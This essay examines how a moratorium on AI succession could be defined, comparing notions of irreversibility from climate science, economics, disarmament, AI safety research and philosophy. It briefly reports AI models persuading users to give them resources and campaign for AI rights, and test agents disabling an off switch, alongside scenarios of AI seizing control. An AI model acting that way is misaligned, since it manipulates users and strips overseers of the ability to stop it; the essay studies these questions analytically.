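# Reversible and Irreversible Steps toward AI Succession

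## Why would a moratorium on AI succession need a line between steps?

AI succession means artificial intelligence systems replacing humanity as the beings that decide the future or populate it, whether or not humans survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in the 1980s, but the proposal to postpone succession by agreement is more recent. A moratorium is an agreed suspension of a class of actions until stated conditions are met. Most people who want one for AI succession argue that humanity is not yet in a position to decide the matter, rather than that succession must never happen.

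The word "succession" covers very different situations. Humans might die out while AI systems carry on. Or humans might live on, perhaps in comfort, without any power to direct events. An AI system might have seized that power, or people might have lost it gradually as AI replaced human work and judgement in many small steps, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. In a handover, people deliberately transfer decision-making authority to AI systems because they expect the systems to serve human interests. One situation can lead to another, since a handover on bad terms ends as a loss of control, and people without control survive only as long as whoever has it lets them. The situations differ in whether people could reverse them. Nobody would be left to reverse extinction, and people who had lost control would lack the means to take it back. Whether people could reverse a handover would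 depend on whether they had kept the means to do so.

Some AI safety researchers advocate handover. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, treats full or nearly full deference to AI as one of the main strategies for handling AI risk. Under such deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. Part of the reasoning is that competition makes refusing to rely on AI systems less feasible, on one decision after another, as the systems improve.

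### Successionism and handoverism

In the autumn of 2026, writers disagreed about what to call these positions. The journalist Sigal Samuel had described AI successionists in Vox as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would give it the world even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objected that the term hides a second group, larger in Silicon Valley, whose members reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace the biological species. These posthumans would be people uploaded to computers or merged with machines, whereas the successionists' heirs would be new beings not descended from us. Torres adds that some in this group hope posthumans and ordinary humans will coexist, which Torres thinks implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep a useless species that consumes resources.

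Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Writing the next day, Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, took Musk to be welcoming the replacement of humans by machines.

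In November the debate turned to "handoverism," which Teslo (2026) uses in *Handing over humanity* for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. She starts from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that describes five forms AI rule might take. She sets successionism aside as uncommon and worries more about handoverism because it is common among people who want humanity to survive. She cannot see what democracy would mean under it or at what point most of humanity would have consented. People drawn to handover complain that critics lump them together with people who would welcome human extinction.

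It is fair to distinguish successionism, the view that AI succession would be good or right even at humanity's expense, from handoverism, the view that a handover could be good for humans. But this difference in motive does not settle what a moratorium should cover. A successionist and a handoverist may ask a parliament for the same transfer of power, and if that transfer turns out to be permanent, it is equally permanent whoever asked for it. A moratorium therefore has to describe acts rather than sort people by their motives.

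### The case for succession and the case for waiting

The case for succession rests on kinship and value. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay hostile to the view, collects some of its best-known statements. Moravec called future machines "mind children" and was less alarmed than others because he saw them as ourselves in a more potent form. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has compared AI systems to children whom parents guide and then let go. In a 2017 paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued from value that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than human ones, they would have strong moral reason to let those beings have the planet's resources, even if humans went extinct as a result. Daniel Faggella, who writes of building a "worthy successor", imagines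 a being as far above humans as humans are above rodents. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, summarises Faggella in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as saying that humanity has a duty to bring forth a superior species and then step aside.

Kulveit disagrees and gives several reasons to wait. Nobody understands consciousness, meaning or value well enough to know whether AI successors would have any of these, so replacing humanity could destroy, perhaps permanently, things that people cannot yet describe. Humans are also far from as wise as they could become, individually and collectively, and choosing a handover after reflection, as a wiser humanity might, would be very different from sliding into one under competition. Until then, being persuaded that succession is good is poor evidence that it is. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded users to give them resources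 and campaign for AI rights, without any sign of progress in moral philosophy. Kulveit also questions the legitimacy of succession, since most people want their children to inherit the future and replacing humanity against their wishes would involve force or trickery.

These grounds do not support a moratorium equally. Ignorance is a reason to wait, because people can learn more in the meantime. Concern for legitimacy is a reason to refuse any handover without consent, however long people wait and whether or not the handover is reversible. Someone who cared only about consent would draw the line between steps people had agreed to and steps they had not. The argument from ignorance is the one that makes reversibility matter, because people who learn more later can correct a mistake only if it can still be undone.

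### The long reflection and Hanson's objection

Philosophers already had a name, the long reflection, for a general version of "wait until we know more." In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity proceed in phases. *What is existential security*, a post made up largely of quotations from the book, lists them as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Once humanity is safe in this way, it works out what it values in the long reflection. Ord's standard for taking each bold step that might lock in a large part of the future was enough confidence in the broad shape of the goal, not a finished moral theory. His examples of such steps included genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to take on new biological forms. By that standard, the transformed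 humans in Torres's account would have to wait, as would the AI heirs.

William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, had described the idea in interviews two years earlier, and MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, gathered the passages. MacAskill argued that people today probably hold moral views that will look as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but he thought slavery justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill therefore thought that a safe and technologically powerful civilisation should spend perhaps ten thousand years, with ten billion people taking part, working out what is of value, while locking in as little as possible. It could still pursue what nearly every moral view approves of, such as more empathy, more cooperation and better knowledge of the world. The interviewer, Lucas Perry,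 raised the objection that every year of waiting is a year without the better lives, which is also the natural reply of anyone persuaded by Shiller. MacAskill answered that Earth has at least half a billion habitable years left and the stars far longer, so even a million years is very little.

MacAskill also said that if obedient AI systems already ran the economy, it would be reckless for people to tell them to work out what is right and do it. He would have AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgement to humans, or else transfer the decisions to them gradually, "maybe over a very long time period". A moratorium that followed his line would permit AI management of the economy and forbid the surrender of moral judgement, but there would be no obvious day on which the gradual transfer he allows crossed that line.

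The economist Robin Hanson argued in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) that the long reflection would be a mistake. He noted proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" up to a million years and asked what it would take to stop irreversible change for so long. Hanson argued that people's many small local choices are correlated, because people share expectations and respond to one another. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes so broad that reversing them would take enormous resources, even where reversal is possible in principle. Preventing this kind of drift would mean supervising nearly everything, whereas preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic means stopping a few exceptional events. Hanson wrote that an authority able to supervise so much would deserve the name of world government.

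He then argued that the reflection itself could become irreversible. Generations raised in a static world of discussion would come to think such a world proper. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could block the change, and the pause might last forever. Ord had anticipated part of this problem. He distrusted a single world state because it could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and he guessed that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough. But some of the rules under discussion go further. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested norms to stop any one country from growing populous enough to dominate the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the plan's risks, points out that the United States and its allies may already be that strong, so the reflection might have to begin with a halt to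 immigration.

A second difficulty is that the decisions that get humanity to safety may not be reversible once the reflection begins. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker suggests that environmental damage may be fixable, but he doubts that people could undo technological changes to humans or certain political reforms. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* notes that if reducing risk and keeping options open constantly conflict, it may make no sense to plan for one stage and then the other. MacAskill's more recent thinking is somewhat similar. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he aims for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself. He compares it to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a procedure for making decisions but left the outcomes open. This requires much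 less of the world than a freeze on change, but someone still has to determine which decisions are major enough to go through the procedure.

Hanson's objection is strong against a ban on all practically irreversible change but much weaker against a narrow ban. He accepted that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to consider especially important actions. A moratorium on AI succession could be a slowdown of this kind, provided someone can specify the areas it covers.

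### Which present actions count as succession?

Suppose governments sign a treaty banning AI succession until humanity has thought the matter through. It is hard to say what anyone would have to do differently, because succession is a condition of the whole world, and no single organization sets out to bring it about. Ministries and companies make narrower decisions, such as replacing a firm's bookkeepers with an AI system, giving AI systems command of an army, or launching an AI-run probe to another star. None of these amounts to succession alone, but all are steps toward it, since a world under AI direction would presumably have automated firms and armies, and its machines might well settle other stars.

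A treaty that forbids every step toward AI succession would forbid accounting software, just as a literal ban on interstellar probes would have stopped the launch of Voyager 1 in 1977. Enforcing that ban would take Hanson's all-supervising government. A treaty that forbids only the final step may forbid nothing, because there may be no final step. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, urges decision-makers to track whether and when they are handing off to AI systems, which they would hardly need to do if handoffs were always obvious. Lukas Gloor, in a passage that MichaelA reproduces, says of the future in general that disaster is most likely to come from events passing a point of no return unexpectedly, rather than from careful people carrying out a considered plan. A treaty that forbids only a deliberate final step would not prevent such an accident.

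So "wait before succession" has no content until someone specifies which present actions it covers. Reversibility is the natural test because the reason for waiting is to leave the choice to a better-informed generation. Allowing a reversible step now loses little, since that generation can undo it, but an irreversible step takes away a choice they should have had. Economists have a theory of the value of keeping such choices open, which they call "option value". At first look, the test sorts the examples sensibly. The firm can hire bookkeepers again next year, but the state may find that no remaining human force is strong enough to take command back from the machines, and the agency cannot retrieve a probe that is years into its flight.

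But a step that one firm can reverse may be irreversible for an economy. If every firm automates its accounts in the same decade, there may be no bookkeepers left to hire. Launches that look the same can also have very different consequences. A probe that carries only cameras can't be recalled but is harmless, while one that can build copies of itself at its destination could begin the settlement of the galaxy.

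Five kinds of step are the main candidates for prohibition. Economic delegation transfers production, trade and management to AI systems until people can no longer afford to take the work back. Political handover gives AI systems the authority to make or enforce law, possibly including command of the forces that could remove them. Releasing a self-replicating system, which makes working copies of itself and obtains what they need to run, may put it beyond its makers' control. The loss of skills and infrastructure leaves people formally free to resume control but unable to do so, because nobody remembers how to do the work or the equipment is gone. Value modification, in which an outside influence changes what people or AI systems want, is the strangest candidate because going back may remain possible and easy when nobody wants to anymore.

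## What makes a step irreversible?

All five kinds of step are candidates for prohibition because people might be unable to undo them. But researchers who call a change irreversible rarely explain what they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened 996 articles for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found 91 that relied on either concept. About three quarters of the 91 never defined it. The articles used "irreversible" either in an absolute sense, meaning that a change can never be undone, as when a species dies out, or in a relative sense, meaning that it can't be undone within a period that matters to people. Human extinction would be irreversible in the absolute sense. Most other steps toward AI succession can be irreversible only in the relative sense, so anyone drafting a moratorium has to specify the period.

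### Recovery time in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has defined "irreversible" in two ways. Its 2013 assessment, in wording that Buhr and colleagues reprint, defines a disturbed state as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the system took to reach that state. The current definition, in the IPCC's *Glossary*, instead requires recovery to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

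The two wordings can classify the same step in opposite ways. Suppose a country spends thirty years handing its power grid to AI systems, and its engineers would need another thirty to take it back. The step is reversible under the older wording, because recovery takes no longer than the change did. Under the newer wording, it is irreversible for anyone whose time scale of interest is ten years. Suppose instead that a government hands its courts to AI overnight and would need two years to restore them. This step is irreversible under the older wording but reversible under the newer one, on the same ten-year scale. The newer wording is the better guide to gradual disempowerment, because the older one allows more time for recovery the more slowly a change happens.

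Whether a step counts as irreversible depends heavily on the time scale someone chooses. According to the IPCC, 15 to 40 percent of a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years, and natural processes need several hundred thousand years to remove the last of it. Those processes can therefore reverse the increase, but not within the lifetime of anyone alive today. Buhr and colleagues note that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Someone planning for MacAskill's ten-thousand-year reflection could call a step reversible if undoing it took three centuries, although about ten generations would live and die without the option it removed.

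The IPCC definitions also count only recovery by natural processes. People would have to undo a step toward AI succession themselves, for example by hiring civil servants to restaff an abandoned ministry, and somebody would have to pay for that work.

### Cost in economics and disarmament

*Reversal Costs* (Mielniczuk and Pi, 2016) defines a reversal cost as the cost of undoing a decision and argues that such costs are in the background of all decision-making. To estimate this cost, people have to agree on what counts as going back. Nothing returns to exactly the state it was in, which leads some people to conclude that every choice is irreversible. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) avoids this conclusion by defining reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system functions. Reversibility then comes in degrees, from flexibility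 through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end.

He judges irreversibility by how long the impacts last, how difficult or expensive it is to revoke the action, and whether people would accept a substitute for what they lost. The last depends on whether they want the identical thing back or something that does the same job. A city that has dismissed its tram drivers can train new ones, and most passengers won't mind the change. But a community that has lost the last native speakers of its language may not regard a revival from recordings as the same language.

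Verbruggen measures how revocable an action is by its revoking costs, which change over time. These costs are only one of three things that reversibility depends on, so an action can be easy to revoke while its effects remain. A government that issued a decree letting AI systems judge asylum claims could repeal it in an afternoon, but the repeal would not rehire the caseworkers or bring back people already deported. For the same reason, a law that lapses after five years unless parliament renews it makes a delegation revocable but not necessarily reversible.

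Defining irreversibility by cost also leaves room for judgement and evasion. Buhr and colleagues point out that calling a change irreversible may express a decision that it is "too costly to reverse", which depends on what somebody is willing to pay. Verbruggen adds that cost–benefit analysis fails in the most complex cases, where many of the trade-offs have no price. For example, taking power back from a system that controls the police might cause deaths as well as cost money.

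In nuclear disarmament, irreversibility is the aim. States have discussed it at the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Mayhew (2025) finds that their shared understanding of the term has remained rather general. Absolute irreversibility is of little use to them as a standard. In a meeting briefing, Wilton Park (2023), a British forum for international policy discussions, found it hard to conceive of a state that could not rebuild its weapons programme. The expertise will last for many generations, civilian nuclear power keeps much of the infrastructure in place, and governments can change their minds quickly. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) proposed a practical definition instead. According to researchers at the University of York, it placed disarmament on a spectrum based on the time, cost and difficulty of rearming.

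Each step can be placed on a spectrum of reversibility. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, estimates how hard each of nine activities on the path to disarmament would be to reverse and how hard it would be to verify. Separate estimates are useful for a moratorium too, since a state could claim to have kept a way back to human control when nobody outside could check.

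New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* calls strong irreversibility a fiction. It argues that because people built nuclear weapons from scratch once, they could do it again, and far more easily now that everyone knows it is possible. The same argument is reassuring about AI, since humans ran their own affairs for millennia and would know that they could do so again. But it assumes that the knowledge and infrastructure survive, and it considers a state rebuilding on its own territory with its own resources. People trying to take back control from AI systems might not have territory or resources of their own.

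### Reachability in AI safety research

AI safety researchers encountered irreversibility in robotics. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of them may break it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most learning methods assumed a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". That assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

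They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. They call a policy, or rule for choosing actions, safe at level δ if some return policy would bring the helicopter home with probability at least δ after it is recalled. The definition includes the moment of recall but no deadline for getting home.

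Safety in this sense is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the same action appears both in a policy that keeps an adequate chance of return and in another that is certain to end in a state with no exit. A treaty that listed forbidden acts one by one could miss this kind of danger, because the danger depends on what people do next. In another example, the robot can be sure that a way home exists without knowing which of two equally likely routes it is, so any return plan it commits to has only an even chance of working. Moldovan and Abbeel also proved that deciding whether any policy meets their standard is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They therefore used a stricter test that a computer can run quickly, though it excludes some safe policies.

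Whether a robot can get home is a yes-or-no matter once someone has set δ, and it gives no idea of how much a mistake has closed off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that grows with the damage. They defined the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

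where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of moves that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With $\gamma = 1$, reachability is the best available chance of ever getting there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which they also tried, a state that is certainly ten moves away scores 0.90, one a hundred moves away 0.37, and one five hundred moves away less than 0.01. A very slow return then counts as almost no return.

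The simplest penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the original state. It is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either makes the original state unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s';s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'$ is a baseline state, and $|S|$ is the number of states. Suppose an agent could reach all of a hundred states, with no discounting. Pushing a box aside closes off five of them, and pushing it into a corner closes off sixty. Relative reachability gives penalties of 0.05 and 0.6, while the simple penalty is 1 in both cases if neither push leaves a way back to the starting state. In simulated grid worlds, agents under the simple penalty took a shortcut that left the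 box stuck in a corner. Agents under relative reachability took a longer route that kept the box movable.

The choice of baseline also mattered. When the baseline was the starting state, agents under relative reachability took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. A moratorium that compared every change with the world on the day of signing would encourage similar interference, which was Hanson's complaint about the long reflection. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, that incentive disappears, but the agent is excused for any damage that would have occurred anyway. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Competing firms could use the same defense, each claiming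 that its rivals would have automated the work regardless.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores resources other than time, weights all states equally although people value some much more than others, and takes too much computation to calculate exactly outside toy worlds. Equal weighting would be a serious flaw in a test of whether a step toward succession is reversible, because an AI-run economy might close off only a tiny fraction of the world's possible states, but that fraction could include every state in which humans govern themselves.

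Experience can also show whether a step is reversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) reports that Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to reset the environment after the first finished. The value that the reset policy assigns to a state shows when the first policy has done something irreversible. A country could do something similar by handing a delegated function back to people for a month to see whether they could still run it.

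### A definition with three thresholds

These definitions can be combined into one test. A step is reversible if some available policy restores the earlier options with probability at least $p$, within time $T$, at a cost of at most $C$:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \Pr\left(\tau_\pi \le T \ \text{ and } \ c_\pi \le C\right) \ \ge\ p$$

$\Pi$ is the set of policies available to those who want to go back, $\tau_\pi$ is the time policy $\pi$ takes to restore the earlier options, and $c_\pi$ is the policy's cost. A step that fails the test is irreversible relative to those three thresholds.

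Suppose people try once a year to take back a function they have delegated, and each attempt has the same chance $q$ of success, whatever happened before. The chance that they succeed within $T$ years is $1-(1-q)^T$.

| Chance of success each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
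| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 40% | 64% |

If the law requires an even chance of return within five years, a step with a 20% yearly chance of return is reversible and a step with a 2% yearly chance is not. If it requires a 90% chance within five years, neither step is reversible, since the first would need eleven years and the second 114. If it requires only an even chance within fifty years, both are reversible. The classification therefore depends on the required probability $p$ and the time limit $T$ as well as on the step itself. Whoever chooses $p$ and $T$ decides how much risk of being stuck people today may impose on people who later want to go back.

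The cost limit can matter just as much. If each attempt costs a billion euros and the limit is three billion, people get three attempts instead of five, and the chance of reversing the 20% step falls from 67% to 49%, just under even.

Averages can mislead here, as Moldovan and Abbeel warned. Suppose the yearly chance of reversing a step is equally likely to be 40% or zero. The average is 20%, but the chance of success within five years is 46%, not the 67% that a known 20% yearly chance would give, and it can never exceed 50%. Waiting also helps less if the chance shrinks as people forget how to do the work. If it starts at 20% and halves every year, the total reaches 34% after five years and never gets to 35%. For a step like that, a longer deadline adds very little, and the chance of success depends mainly on how soon people begin.

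### Why undoing the cause may not undo the effect

Restoring the earlier conditions does not restore the earlier options when a system shows hysteresis, which means that the threshold for going back differs from the threshold for the original change. Buhr and colleagues quote the climate scientist Tim Lenton, who calls a change irreversible if the system does not recover when the pressure on it returns below the tipping point, so that recovery takes a larger change in the pressure.

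Suppose a firm pays its bookkeepers €100,000 a year. Switching to an AI service would cost €50,000 once, and switching back would cost €200,000, because the firm would have to recruit and train a new team. The managers spread one-off costs over five years, so they count switching as €10,000 a year and switching back as €40,000 a year. They will therefore switch to AI when the service costs less than €90,000 a year, and switch back only when it costs more than €140,000. Between those prices, the firm keeps whichever it already has.

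If the price of the service now falls from €95,000 to €85,000, the firm switches to AI. If the price then returns to €95,000, the cause of the switch is gone, but the firm still uses AI. At a price of €85,000, a government could have kept the bookkeepers in their jobs with a tax of €5,000 a year on the service. To bring them back, it would need a tax of more than €55,000, eleven times as much.

The gap can widen over time. If the cost of rebuilding the team rises by €50,000 a year, the price at which the firm would return rises by €10,000 a year. If no one is left to train new bookkeepers, no tax will bring them back. Buhr and colleagues note that some ecologists treat irreversible change this way, as a stronger form of hysteresis in which no backward shift is possible.

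### Four questions about any step

A legislator could apply the test to any proposed step by asking whether the earlier state can be rebuilt and, if so, how quickly and with how much effort. If people are extinct, no policy in $\Pi$ works, and the other questions don't arise. Otherwise, whether the state can be rebuilt depends partly on how closely it has to resemble the old one, which was Verbruggen's point about substitutes. The effort needed to reverse a step should be estimated separately from the effort needed to take it because, with hysteresis, a change that was easy to make can be very hard to undo.

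The same change can be reversible for one party and irreversible for another, and a measure of reversibility that ignores this can give dangerous results. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch, which would otherwise end the run before they reached their goal. The agents disabled the switch when they were penalised only for making states less reachable than they would have been if the agents had done nothing. Being switched off would have left an agent fewer states to reach, so disabling the switch presumably counted as no loss, although it took an option away from anyone who might have wanted to use it. Under a moratorium, a step would have to count as reversible only if humans could reverse it, if necessary against the resistance of the systems they were trying to replace.

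None of the formal definitions covers whether people will still want to reverse the step. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that somebody recalls the helicopter, and the three-threshold formula uses the best return policy whether or not anyone would choose it. Disarmament specialists do worry about changes of mind, because a state that keeps the means to rearm may come to want to. With value modification the worry is the opposite, that people may stop wanting to resume control. An inspector who checked only $p$, $T$ and $C$ would approve a society that had kept every skill, machine and legal power it needed to resume control, even if nobody in it would ever choose to use them.

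## Is every choice irreversible?

Verbruggen avoided the conclusion that every choice is irreversible by asking whether people can restore how well a system works, rather than its exact state. Someone who accepts that conclusion could answer that he has changed the subject. Time runs one way, so every act permanently rules out the histories in which it did not happen. If so, the word "irreversible" does not distinguish handing an army to AI from drinking a cup of coffee, and a moratorium on irreversible steps would forbid either everything or nothing.

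In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) accepts that "[a]ll losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. A couple who divorce will still have spent those years married. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use the land for anything else that May, even if a later government tears the road up. Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it, and that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough.

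The answer depends partly on what "irreversible" means. In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. In physics, a process is irreversible if it increases total entropy (roughly, disorder), and every real process does. A doctor who calls kidney damage irreversible means that no treatment will restore the function. An economist who calls an investment irreversible means that the investor cannot recover the money. Sunstein's examples are advertising, which has no resale value, and office equipment, which sells for much less than it cost. Every choice is irreversible in the physical sense, but that does not make every choice irreversible in the other two. Buying a bond, for example, is reversible in the economic sense.

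### Arendt on why nobody can undo a deed

In *The Human Condition*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt gave a version of the objection that does not depend on physics. She distinguished making things from acting among other people. A carpenter's work ends with the finished table, but someone who acts among other people starts a process that others react to, so its consequences multiply unpredictably and have no natural end. She wrote that people have always been able to destroy what they made, but have never been able to undo, or even reliably control, the processes they start by acting.

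By that standard, a city that lets an AI system allocate school places for three years cannot reverse the step, even if it then gives the job back to officials who do it exactly as before. Children will have gone to different schools and made different friends, and some families will have moved house to suit the system's rules.

Arendt's remedy for irreversibility is forgiveness, which releases people from the consequences of what they did without knowing what they were doing. Without it, she argued, our capacity to act would be confined to a single deed from which we could never recover. Forgiveness does not change the past, but it lets the people involved begin something new. So even on her account, people do not need to be able to undo the past as long as they can still start again.

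Arendt also thought that forgiveness, which works only among people, cannot remedy some processes. Modern science had begun to act into nature, starting what she called "processes of no return". She could therefore hold that no deed can be undone and still think some deeds far more dangerous than others.

### The options that remain

Suppose one person spends a year's savings, €12,000, on a trip. Another sells her family's only archive, forty letters that nobody has copied, to a dealer for the same sum. Neither can change the past. But if the traveller's income doesn't fall, a year later he has €12,000 again and can do almost anything he could have done with the first €12,000. By then, the dealer has sold the letters to forty different buyers. The family can no longer read them, lend them to a historian or leave them to a grandchild, and more money won't change that unless the buyers are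 willing to sell.

Choices differ in reversibility when we compare what people can still do afterward, rather than what has already happened. Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible One-Hit and Reversible Sustaining Causation*, call a cause irreversible when returning it to its earlier state does not return the effect to its earlier state, as in hysteresis. Sometimes reversal is strictly impossible, as when a patient dies. Sometimes it is impossible in practice, as when someone burns a letter and would have to gather up the smoke. Neither case is irreversible merely because time has passed.

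This reply assumes that the past matters only through what it leaves people able to do, and that somebody has decided which features of the present to compare. Reachability measures in AI safety research depend on the same kind of decision. If a programmer includes the date in the description of a state, no state recurs, so every earlier state has a reachability of zero. The simple penalty for leaving the starting state is then 1 for every action, including doing nothing. The measure becomes useful only when the programmer leaves out the date and most of what has happened. Similarly, a couple can still take a holiday in Greece next year, but not one in the summer when their daughter was six.

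Counting options is not enough either. The woman who sold the letters now has €12,000, which lets her do many things she couldn't do before, so she may have more options overall. To call her loss serious, we have to say that the few options she gave up matter more than the many she gained.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Another reply, which Verbruggen and the disarmament specialists already rely on, is that irreversibility comes in degrees. In *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, the legal scholar J.B. Ruhl (2007) agrees that nobody can unwind time, but he thinks people who use the word in practice are asking how hard it would be to return a system to roughly its old trajectory. He uses the term "high-resistance irreversibility" for cases where the effort may be more than a society can manage. Resistance increases when very many people are involved, when they dislike changing course,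 when effects build up past thresholds, and when the system is entangled with others. A city that delegated the allocation of school places to an AI system for three years would meet little resistance, whereas a country whose schools, employers and tax office had all adapted to one AI system would meet a great deal.

How reversible an event is also depends on circumstances. A cardiac arrest that is reversible in a hospital may be irreversible on a mountain. In *Death and irreversibility*, Egonsson (2009) argues that this dependence probably doesn't invalidate a definition of death and might even be desirable in a policy criterion.

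If irreversibility comes in degrees, the word "irreversible" can still distinguish between choices even when every choice is somewhat irreversible. Every object has some temperature, and people still need to know which ones will burn them. But this assumes that different kinds of difficulty fit on one scale. If the dealer still had all forty letters and wanted €15,000 for them, the family could buy them back tomorrow for €3,000 more than it received. The traveller needs a year but pays no premium. Which act was easier to reverse depends on how much a year is worth in euros.

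A more serious problem is that the losses that are hardest to reverse need not be the ones that matter most. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth or a tiny forest with no wildlife is irreversible, but nobody thinks either loss calls for special precautions. Ruhl adds that irreversibility is "normatively neutral" in the systems sense, so an irreversible change can be an improvement. A child who has learned to read can't go back to seeing a page as meaningless shapes, so a treaty that set only a probability, a time limit and a cost limit would forbid teaching children to read.

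### Things without substitutes

One way to exclude such cases is to count only the loss of things that have no substitute. Sunstein finds this idea in environmental ethics. People who call the loss of a species irreversible mean that it was qualitatively distinctive and that no money or other good can replace it. They need not think it infinitely valuable. People see their own children as irreplaceable too, yet they take only some of the precautions that would protect them. This test explains the difference between the traveller and the seller better than counting options does. Another €12,000 would replace the traveller's savings, but someone else's old letters wouldn't replace the family's.

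But as with the language revived from recordings, whether something has a substitute depends on what people value it for. Sunstein cites the political theorist Robert Goodin's argument that an artificial watercourse cannot adequately replace a wild river if people value the river for its origins and history. An angler who only wanted fish might be satisfied with the artificial one, and measuring the water further would not settle the disagreement.

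The same judgement can decide the result of a numerical test. Suppose the family tries to buy its letters back, and each of the forty owners independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to sell. The chance of recovering all forty is about 1.5 percent, while the chance of recovering at least thirty-six is 63 percent. If a law counts a sale as reversible only when restoration has at least an even chance, this sale was irreversible if the family wants every letter and reversible if thirty-six would do, and only the family can say which it is. Sunstein's later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) notes that a loss can be irreparable because nothing people can do about it is enough, and that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough.

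Even in medicine, the line between reversible and irreversible is not purely technical. *The Irreversibility of Death (1993)* discusses a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center protocol that allowed doctors to declare a patient dead while medical resuscitation was still possible. According to the paper, such a patient is irreversibly dead because "irreversible" is best understood here as an ethical term. One interpretation is that doctors may be able to resuscitate the patient but have no right to do so.

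For AI succession, the dispute over what counts as a substitute is close to the dispute over succession itself. Suppose an AI system makes laws that citizens like better than their parliament's. The system is a substitute for people who value parliament for its laws, but not for people who value governing themselves. Both groups could agree on the probability, time and cost of restoring parliament. Similarly, a successionist who believes that AI heirs would carry on everything worthwhile in humanity could agree that human extinction is irreversible and still deny that anything irreplaceable would be lost. Drafters who list humanity as irreplaceable in a moratorium are rejecting that view. I see no way for them to stay neutral, and they should not leave the choice to engineers, who can estimate the chance of getting something back only after somebody has decided what has to come back and what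 would count as having it.

### Refraining closes options too

Even people who agree on what is irreplaceable face a harder version of the objection, because refraining from an act also closes options. Sunstein therefore writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, he observes, the oil will not be available when it otherwise would have been. Some American appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and to halt projects on that ground, but they made an exception where halting the project would itself do irreparable harm. For example, blocking a logging road could prevent the removal of diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

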